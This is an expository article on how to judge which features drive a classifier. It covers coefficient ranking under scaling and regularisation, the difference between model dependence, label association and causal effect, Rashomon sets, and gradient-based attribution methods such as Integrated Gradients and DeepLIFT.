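# Finding the Features That Drive a Classifier: Coefficient Size, Attribution Scores and Causal Influence

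## Three questions about an influential feature

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam", or chest scans into "tumour" or "no tumour". Engineers rarely write its rules by hand. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples already marked with the right answer, called the *label*. The classifier may then predict very well, but training doesn't show why it makes those predictions. People who build or audit classifiers therefore ask which inputs drive the predictions, and the usual answer is a ranked list.

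The items on that list are *features*. A feature is one input variable of a classifier, such as the number of times a word occurs in a review, the brightness of a pixel or a patient's blood pressure. In large neural networks, researchers also treat internal activations as features. These are the numbers that one part of the network computes for the next.

### Coefficients and attribution scores

A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's *coefficient* or *weight*, and adds up the products together with a constant b:

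z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Logistic regression, a widely used linear classifier, then turns z into a probability with the logistic function, P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and positive scores give higher probabilities.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a film review with six features and invented coefficients:

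| Feature | Value in the review | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

With b = 0.1, the score is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The exclamation mark has the third-largest coefficient but contributes nothing, because the review contains none. Length has one of the smallest coefficients but contributes more than any other feature except the two word counts.

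A feature's *global importance* summarises its part in the classifier's behaviour over many inputs, while its *local importance* concerns one input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method assigns age a single score, while a local method assigns it a separate score for each patient.

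A *deep classifier* is a neural network with several layers, each of which computes new numbers from the layer before. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. Features mix with one another at every layer, so no single coefficient shows how much a feature counts. Explanation methods instead give each feature an *attribution score*, a number for the part it played in one prediction. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the task as distributing a model's prediction score over its features. For a model that makes loan decisions, the scores show an applicant how much each item on the form counted. Many methods compare the input under study with a *baseline*, which is a reference input (such as an all-black image) or a set of inputs. Methods distribute the prediction score in different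 ways, so two of them can give the same feature different attribution scores for the same prediction.

### Three meanings of "influential"

When people call a word near the top of such a list "influential", they can mean at least three different things.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, trained a logistic regression classifier to tell positive from negative book reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. They discuss the negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Their classifier gave "free" a coefficient of −1.41.

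*Model dependence* means that the classifier's output changes when the feature changes and all other inputs stay fixed. The output of Wang and Culotta's classifier depends on "free". The word's coefficient of −1.41 multiplies the odds of a positive verdict by e⁻¹·⁴¹, or about 0.24, so adding "free" to a sentence with a probability of 0.70 lowers that probability to 0.36. This dependence is a property of the classifier's mathematical function, so anyone who can run the classifier can check it without knowing anything about books or readers. Researchers call importance scores *faithful* to the extent that they match what the model does under such changes.

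*Label association* means that the feature and the true label are statistically dependent in the data. For a word, this means that the share of positive reviews differs between reviews that contain it and reviews that don't. Anyone with enough labelled reviews could check this by counting, without using the classifier. For "free" the answer is again yes, since the word is frequent in negative Kindle reviews, which is how the classifier learned its coefficient.

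A feature has a *causal effect on the outcome* if changing it in the world would change the outcome that the label records. Testing for this effect requires an *intervention*, which means setting a feature to a chosen value and observing what changes, rather than observing the value it happens to have. Changing "boring" to "interesting" makes the sentence express a favourable opinion, while changing "free" to "new" doesn't affect the opinion. Wang and Culotta count a word as causal in this sense if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in assigning the label, so "boring" is causal and "free" isn't.

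The example depends on what counts as the outcome. In the Kindle data the labels come from star ratings, which don't change when a researcher later edits the text. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the direction of causation in such tasks is open to dispute, because the writer's opinion produces the text, but the text produces the judgement of an annotator who reads it. The swap works cleanly if the outcome is the opinion that a reader finds in the sentence. It also works, more loosely, if the outcome is the reviewer's own opinion, since a reviewer who would have written "interesting" thinks differently of the book, but one who would have left out "free" may not.

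*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes all three notions precise by defining when a feature is irrelevant. Here f is the classifier's function, Xⱼ is the feature and Y is the label.

- The model does not depend on the feature if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in that feature.
- The feature has no association with the label if P(Y | Xⱼ = x) is the same for every value x. A stricter version looks at whether the feature adds any information once all the other features are known.
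- The feature has no causal effect if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every value x, where "do" marks a value that someone has set by intervention.

The first of these definitions leaves out the data, and the second the classifier. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discussed an earlier form of this contrast in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argued that the right choice depends on the application.

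### Confounders and spurious correlations

One plausible reason "free" turns up in negative reviews is that people download free books they would never have paid for, and like fewer of them. The price of the book would then affect both the wording of the review and the reader's verdict. A variable like this, which influences both the feature and the outcome, is called a *confounder*. It makes the two go together even if neither affects the other. It is also easy to mistake a feature for the thing it stands for. Deleting the word "free" from reviews would not change what readers think of a book, though charging for the book might well do so.

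A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that does not come from the feature's effect on the label and can vanish in new data. Eisenstein's example is the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews. Changing the subject from pizza to a film usually doesn't change the label, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. We can also easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to fail when the classifier is used on reviews by other people.

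Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how much such a failure lowers a classifier's performance. They trained deep classifiers to tell cats from dogs after placing a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The score was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, so testing only on those would not have revealed the failure. It fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark appeared on half the images regardless of the animal.

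Researchers use "spurious" more loosely than this definition allows. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found the word applied both to features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, and to features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. The word "not" doesn't reliably predict the label on its own, but a reader has to take it into account to judge a review correctly. A classifier should ignore the punctuation and use the negation, so it makes sense to reserve "spurious" for features like the punctuation.

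Association and causal effect coincide when someone assigns a feature's values at random. No confounder can then influence those values, so any remaining association with the outcome must come from the feature itself. Raskutti and colleagues prove the equivalence for this case, and randomised trials in medicine rely on the same reasoning. Feature values in classifier training data are hardly ever assigned at random. For example, reviewers choose their words, and patients arrive with the blood pressure they have.

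### When the answers differ

The answer is yes to all three questions for "boring" and to two of them for "free". Other combinations are also possible, as a few invented cases show.

If a classifier is trained on forty reviews, and the only three that mention a Tuesday are negative, the training algorithm may well give "Tuesday" a large negative coefficient. The model then depends on a feature that has no association with the label in reviews generally. Small samples can cause this, and so can suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the label that improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. More data does not remove suppressor variables.

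The opposite happens when a hospital records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A flu classifier can put all its weight on the Celsius column and none on the Fahrenheit column. The model's output then doesn't depend on the Fahrenheit column, even though that column is just as informative about flu. Another training run might have split the weight between the columns and made the same prediction for every real patient, so which column gets listed as important depends on chance in training.

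In the same classifier, a feature can influence the model's prediction and be associated with the label even though changing it would not change the outcome. A drug that lowers the patient's fever also lowers the predicted probability of flu, but the patient still has flu. This can happen without a confounder, because the outcome (flu) causes the feature (fever). Haufe and colleagues warn against inferring that a change that affects the model's output would also affect the real outcome.

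A model can predict well and still rely on a feature that has no effect on the target. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes models that gave substantial importance to a personnel variable with no causal link to the target. Personnel correlated strongly with the target because it was confounded with size. The models did well on test data but badly on what-if questions, which a manager would want answered when deciding whether to change the staffing.

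A list of influential features can also omit a cause of the outcome. Suppose a vaccine prevents infection only by raising antibody levels, and a classifier predicts infection from both the dose and the antibody level. The dose adds nothing to the prediction once the antibody level is known, so its coefficient can be zero. A reader who interpreted the coefficients as causal effects would wrongly conclude that the vaccine does nothing.

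A feature can influence an outcome without being associated with it. Suppose two switches control the light on a staircase, and flipping either one always changes it. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. A deep classifier that receives both positions can learn the rule, and its output will depend on both. A linear classifier cannot represent the rule, and its best fit to such data gives both switches a coefficient of zero. The same can happen in language. In Eisenstein's model of restaurant reviews, "was" and "wasn't" combine with words like "delicious" and "disappointing". With the right balance of frequencies, neither the verb nor the adjective is associated with the verdict, although changing either can reverse it.

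A large coefficient or a high attribution score makes a feature a candidate for testing, and the right test depends on the claim. Changing the feature and rerunning the classifier tests whether the model depends on it. Testing whether the feature is associated with the label requires labelled data, preferably data not used in training. A causal claim requires an experiment or defensible assumptions about how the data came about, and attribution scores do not supply those assumptions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under conditions that people rarely state and that real data satisfy even more rarely.

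## Ranking features by the size of their coefficients

Analysts usually find the features that drive a linear classifier by fitting a logistic regression, sorting the features by the absolute value of their coefficients, and keeping either the top k or everything above a threshold. The sign of each coefficient gives the direction of the influence. *Coefficient Magnitudes (in Linear Models)*, a catalogue entry on the technique from the Alan Turing Institute, recommends it as straightforward and transparent, but also lists several ways it can mislead.

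The training algorithm chooses coefficients that give the true labels a high probability. When there are far more features than examples, as often happens when the features are words, no finite set of coefficients is best. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) note in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* that the coefficients then grow towards infinity as the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Software therefore adds a penalty for large coefficients. An *L2 penalty* (ridge) is a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. An *L1 penalty* (lasso) is λ times the sum of their absolute values, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

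In the simplest case, linear regression with uncorrelated features on a common scale, ridge and lasso penalties don't change the order of the coefficients. According to the formulas in Zou and Hastie (2005), *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, ridge divides every coefficient by the same number, and the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Coefficients of 3.0, 1.6 and 0.4 might become 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2 under ridge, or 2.5, 1.1 and 0 under the lasso. The top two features are the same either way, but a threshold of 1.0 keeps one feature under ridge and two under the lasso, so a fixed threshold is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the penalty.

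### What one coefficient means

The odds of a positive verdict are P/(1 − P), and logistic regression makes their logarithm a weighted sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w·x + b

Raising feature j by one unit while holding the other inputs fixed changes the log-odds by exactly wⱼ, whatever the values of the other inputs, but the change in probability depends on those values. With a coefficient of 1.0, a one-unit increase raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, point out that in non-linear models generally, the expected change in the outcome depends on the starting values of the inputs.

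For a fixed classifier, this statement about intervening on the model's input is true however the training algorithm arrived at wⱼ. The condition that the change "leaves the other inputs alone" can be hard to meet in practice. In Jurafsky and Martin's film-review classifier, adding a positive word also makes the review longer, and length has its own coefficient.

So each coefficient, taken singly, is exact. The trouble comes from comparing them.

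### Units and spread

A coefficient is an amount per unit, so its size depends on the unit. If height in metres has a coefficient of 2, height in centimetres has a coefficient of 0.02, and the predictions are identical. In a real example from *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007), a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height has a slope of 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile.

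The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread around their mean. The product, called a *standardised coefficient*, is the change in the score for a typical difference in the feature instead of a one-unit difference. A tutorial from the software library scikit-learn, *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, shows the effect of this scaling on a model that predicts the logarithm of wages from a 1985 survey of 534 people. The model isn't a classifier, but the scaling works the same way. The products below use standard deviations for the whole survey.

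| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.43 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.36 |

Union membership has the largest raw coefficient in the model, but it falls well below the other three features once the coefficients are adjusted for how much each feature varies.

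Gelman recommends dividing numerical features by two standard deviations and leaving yes/no features as they are. A yes/no feature that splits the data evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations. Dividing numerical features by only one standard deviation would make them look half as important as they should in comparison. He applies this to a logistic regression that predicts whether New York apartments have rodents. The coefficient for the number of defects in the apartment rises from 0.49 to 1.47, while the coefficient for an indicator for white residents stays at −0.56, so defects replace the indicator as the top-ranked feature.

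King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, objects that standardised coefficients mix the relationship he wants to measure with the variance of the feature in one data set. He takes three points, with x = 2, 4, 4 and y = 5, 5, 6. The slope is 0.25, and the standardised coefficient (which he also divides by the standard deviation of y) is 0.50. Adding a fourth point at x = 20 and y = 9.5, exactly on the fitted line, leaves the slope unchanged but raises the standardised coefficient to 0.98.

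King also doubts that a single ranking exists. In his hypothetical regression, eating one more apple a week saves 1.5 visits to the doctor a year and one more orange saves 0.25, so apples rank higher per piece. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges five cents, oranges rank higher per dollar, because a dollar's worth of oranges saves five visits and a dollar's worth of apples saves three.

Standardising a coefficient with the feature's ordinary standard deviation creates a mismatch, because the coefficient describes a change with the other features fixed, while the standard deviation describes how the feature varies when the others vary too. *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a note that draws on a 1994 article by Johan Bring, uses a standardised coefficient that corrects for this mismatch. For linear regression, it ranks features in the same order as their t-statistics, which are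 the coefficients divided by their standard errors. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect altogether in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (1986).

These objections apply most strongly to someone who wants to learn about the world from the coefficients. An auditor may only want to know which features most affect a classifier's scores among the people it will score. The ranking should then account for how much each feature varies among those people, provided that the auditor measures this variation on them and not on training data, which may differ.

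### Rare features

A word with a large coefficient can have a small average effect, because most words are absent from most texts. Suppose "unwatchable" has a coefficient of −3.0 and occurs in one of 1,000 film reviews, while "good" has a coefficient of 0.8 and occurs in 400 of them. In the one review that contains it, "unwatchable" lowers the score by 3.0 and probably determines the classification. Averaged over all 1,000 reviews, the size of its contribution is only 0.003, compared with 0.32 for "good".

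The film-review table multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value in one text. Multiplying by the feature's frequency instead gives its average contribution across many predictions. This frequency-weighted list is more useful for describing the classifier's usual behaviour. Someone looking for accidents of training may well prefer the raw coefficients, because a rare word with a huge coefficient could plausibly be one.

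Penalties distort the comparison further, since they shrink rare features more than common ones. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work this out for linear regression with uncorrelated features. Suppose a yes/no feature is "yes" in a share q of n examples. Without noise or rescaling, an L2 penalty turns a true coefficient w into

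w · nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ)

With n = 1,000 and λ = 10, a true coefficient of 2 comes out as 1.92 if the feature is present in half the examples and as 0.99 if it is present in 1% of them. A threshold of 1.0 therefore keeps only the common feature, even though both have the same effect.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training removes this bias under an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty requires dividing by the variance instead, and in both cases the estimates become noisier. The choice of scaling can change which features rank highest. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real data sets, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. In one data set, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of zero under the second. In another, a coefficient fell from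 1.8 to zero.

### Duplicated and overlapping features

In news articles, the words "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always appear together. If they always did, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the classifier's predictions. With a sum of 1.4, the predictions would be the same whether the coefficients were 1.4 and 0, 0.7 and 0.7, or 5.0 and −3.6.

An L2 penalty favours the even split, because the squares of 0.7 and 0.7 add up to only 0.98, while those of 1.4 and 0 add up to 1.96. Both words then miss a threshold of 1.0 that either would have passed alone. According to Friedman and colleagues, each of k identical copies of a feature gets 1/k of the coefficient that a single copy would have had, though the exact share is slightly larger because splitting the coefficient lowers the penalty and so weakens the shrinkage. An L1 penalty rules out 5.0 and −3.6 but is the same for every split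 without opposite signs, since the absolute values always add up to 1.4. Zou and Hastie prove both results for identical features. In practice, the lasso tends to keep one of a group of highly correlated features and drop the rest, and which one it keeps may depend on small chance variations in the data.

Real features are more often near-duplicates than exact duplicates. Zou and Hastie show that the *elastic net*, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, forces the coefficients of highly correlated features close together. In slides from a talk, Zou extends the result to a family of classification losses that includes logistic regression.

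Three features can also overlap jointly, as age, education and experience do in the wage model. The first five people in the survey all fit the formula experience = age − education − 6. To the extent that everyone does, an analyst can add 0.031 to the coefficient of age, subtract 0.031 from those of experience and education, adjust the constant b, and get almost the same predictions. The coefficient of age is then zero. The standardised coefficient of experience drops from 0.43 to about 0.05 and that of education from 0.14 to about 0.06, barely ahead of union membership. Most of these features' lead in the table came from large coefficients of opposite sign that nearly cancelled.

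The scikit-learn tutorial shows that a stronger L2 penalty spreads the weight across age and experience, giving both positive coefficients. An L1 penalty sets one of the two coefficients to zero, although that feature may still be associated with wages.

### More than two classes

A classifier that sorts articles into sport, politics and finance has a separate list of coefficients for each class. It computes a score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

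P(class k) = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Adding the same vector c to every wₖ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(c·x), which cancels. For example, if "goal" has coefficients of 2, 0 and −1 for the three classes, changing them to 7, 5 and 4 gives the same probabilities. Since c can hold a different number for each feature, adding 10 to the coefficient of "the" in every class could put "the" at the top of all three lists without changing any prediction.

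Different software packages use different versions of the coefficients. Friedman and colleagues prove that an L2 penalty shifts each feature's coefficients until their mean across the classes is zero, while an L1 penalty shifts them until their median is zero. The coefficients for "goal" would be 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33 with the L2 penalty, and 2, 0 and −1 with the L1 penalty. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes a third convention, which subtracts the last class's coefficients from every class's coefficients, giving 3, 1 and 0.

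These shifts don't change the difference between two classes' coefficients. For "goal", the sport coefficient minus the politics coefficient is always 2, which is the change in the log-odds of sport against politics for each extra occurrence of the word. Ranking words by this difference therefore avoids the problem, but it only shows which words indicate sport rather than politics, which is narrower than showing which words indicate sport.

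### Rankings on other samples

Training on a different sample would give different coefficients, and a confidence interval indicates how much they might vary. In Gelman's rodent model, the rescaled coefficient for defects is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.14, so a rough 95% interval runs from 1.19 to 1.75. The next three features have coefficients of 0.56, 0.51 and 0.37 in absolute size, each with a standard error of about 0.16. Defects looks secure in first place, but the order of the other three could easily be different in another sample. Ordinary standard errors assume the model was fitted without a penalty. If a penalty has shrunk the coefficients, a 95% interval can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

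Refitting is a more direct check. Scikit-learn's tutorial fits the almost unpenalised wage model 25 times, each time on a different four-fifths of the data. In some fits experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in others the signs are reversed. Without age in the model, the coefficient of experience varies much less.

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposed running the lasso or another selection method on many random halves of the data and keeping the features selected in at least a chosen share of the runs. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest about 100 halves and a cutoff between 60% and 90%. Under certain assumptions, the method limits the expected number of irrelevant features selected. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a variant that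 also uses the other half of each split, and showed that the original limit holds for it however few splits the analyst draws.

Stability selection fails on duplicates. If the lasso keeps "Hong" in half of the runs and "Kong" in the other half, neither reaches 60%. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated a harder case with 200 observations and 100 features. Ten features were noisy copies of one strong hidden signal, ten carried weak signals of their own and 80 were noise. Any one of the copies would have been the best single choice for prediction, but the lasso divided its selections among them, so they ranked below many of the weak features. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group. This works well if the analyst knows which features belong together or can estimate it from their correlations.

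### Many models, many rankings

Even with the data fixed, the best-fitting model may have a great many rivals that are almost as accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose to study all of them together. They fix a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference. (The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter.)

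A model's *model reliance* on a feature is its loss after scrambling the feature, divided by its loss before. Scrambling replaces each example's value of the feature with one from another, unrelated example. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 that it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much. If the range is wide, we can't tell from a model's accuracy how much it relies on the feature, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns in the flu classifier.

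Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect its formula, so they looked at models that predict the COMPAS score well, and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. The conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check directly.

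Later work has made it practical to list near-optimal models one by one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the single best decision tree with rankings from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on the anneal data set and −0.22 on a data set about bank customers. Rankings from the best 100 trees were much closer to those from the larger set, with values of 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. The top of the ranking was sometimes more stable than the rest. On anneal, the top-five lists had a similarity of 0.8 out of 1, although the full orders were almost unrelated.

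*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects 1,000 near-optimal logistic regression models for synthetic data with 1,000 strongly correlated features, and scores each feature by the share of models that use it. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 and had a similar importance score, so the two were nearly interchangeable, which an analyst could not have seen from the best model alone.

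### Are linear models transparent?

People often choose linear models because they consider them transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the size and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution". Lipton (2016) is sceptical in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and distinguishes three possible meanings of "transparent".

One test is whether a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. The film-review classifier with six features passes, but one with 50,000 words doesn't, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a linear model of that size. Another test is whether the training algorithm behaves predictably. Lipton favors linear models here because their training can be proved to converge to a unique solution, but the solution isn't unique when there are duplicated features and an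 L1 penalty.

The remaining sense is that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and a ranked list of coefficients depends on this sense. A model with obscure features does not meet it. Lipton warns that the weights can be fragile even when the features are familiar. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. If vaccinated people are more often old or ill, vaccination could have a positive coefficient in a model that omits those features and a negative one in a model that includes them.

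Each coefficient would correctly describe its own model. Editing the vaccination field changes the log-odds by exactly the stated amount, and most deep classifiers don't offer a description this exact. The coefficients are therefore transparent about how the model depends on its inputs, one feature and one unit at a time. This transparency doesn't extend to a feature's association with the label, because a suppressor variable can have a large coefficient with little or no such association. It extends even less to the effect of vaccinating someone.

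## Attribution from gradients

A deep classifier has no fixed coefficient for each feature, because it passes its weighted sums through non-linear functions between layers. The most common is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The whole input determines which ReLUs output zero, so brightening the same pixel can raise the score for "cat" in one picture and lower it in another.

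At any single input, however, each feature has a slope. This slope is the *partial derivative* ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the classifier's output f changes when feature i changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Here f is the score for one class, often taken before softmax turns it into a probability. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients. In a ReLU network, the analogy is exact close to the input, as long as no ReLU switches on or off.

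### The gradient and gradient times input

Software computes the gradient by *backpropagation*. A forward pass calculates the output, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input. This gives the slopes for all features at once, whereas changing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take 10,000 runs of the classifier.

The simplest attribution score is the slope itself, or its absolute value. A plot of the absolute values over an image is a *saliency map*. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that absolute values hide whether a pixel counts for or against the class. *Gradient times input* keeps the sign and multiplies the slope by the feature's value, much as the film-review table multiplied coefficients by word counts:

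scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores fail when the output levels off. For example, suppose a network with one feature computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both scores are 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This problem, known as *saturation*, can plausibly arise whenever an input contains more evidence for a class than the classifier needs.

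Gradient times input can also give scores that are too large. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a ReLU that computes max(0, x − 10). As x rises just past 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, even though the output is still almost 0.

Features that interact cause a similar error. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), each slope is 1, so gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but the output is 1.

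The gradient correctly measures the effect of a very small change. The errors come from using it to measure how much a feature contributed to the whole prediction.

### Integrated Gradients

*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope over a range of inputs instead of taking it at one. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input x. It averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

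IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x (2) gives a score of 1.

In the interaction example with a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). The slope for x₁ equals x₂, which is α, so the slope averages 0.5 along the line. Both features therefore score 0.5, and the scores add up to the true change of 1.

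Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. This property, called *completeness*, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, since each score is then a share of that difference.

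For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With 20 points, the interaction example gives 0.525 for each feature, so the total is 5% too high. With 300 points, the error is about 0.3%. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two don't match.

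Many ways of dividing the total satisfy completeness. If we raise x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raise x₂, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Raising x₂ first swaps the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. SHAP is based on averaging over all the orders, which also gives such features equal scores. The two approaches can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole change to x₁, while averaging over orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

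### SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ ∂f(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each gₖ is normal noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is meant to make noisy saliency maps easier to read. In the saturation example at x = 2, a copy has a slope of 1 only if the noise pushes it below 1. With σ = 1, about 16% of copies do, so the score is about 0.16. With σ = 0.5, the score is only about 0.02. The user has to choose σ, usually without knowing what the right answer would look like.

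*DeepLIFT*, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, also compares the input with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. It first records every unit's value for the baseline and for the input. During the backward pass, its "Rescale" rule replaces the slope of each non-linear function with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the rule uses a ratio of 0.5 instead of the slope of 0. Multiplying by the change in x gives a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

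*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes this rule as Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most of their experiments, especially on simple networks. But they showed that DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply units together.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each unit among the inputs that produced it. If unit j adds up contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ, then input i receives

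Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share that unit j has received. A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. The shares add up to the output only if the network has no constants b, since these absorb a share of their own. In the saturation example the constant takes everything and x scores 0. Ancona and colleagues prove that this version of LRP matches gradient times input on any network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs.

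### Equivalent networks

Two networks can compute the same function by different steps. A method has *implementation invariance* if it always gives such networks the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues require this because the explanation shouldn't depend on which of these networks training happened to produce. Methods that use only the gradients of the complete function meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT doesn't.

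Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with these two functions, which are equal for every input:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

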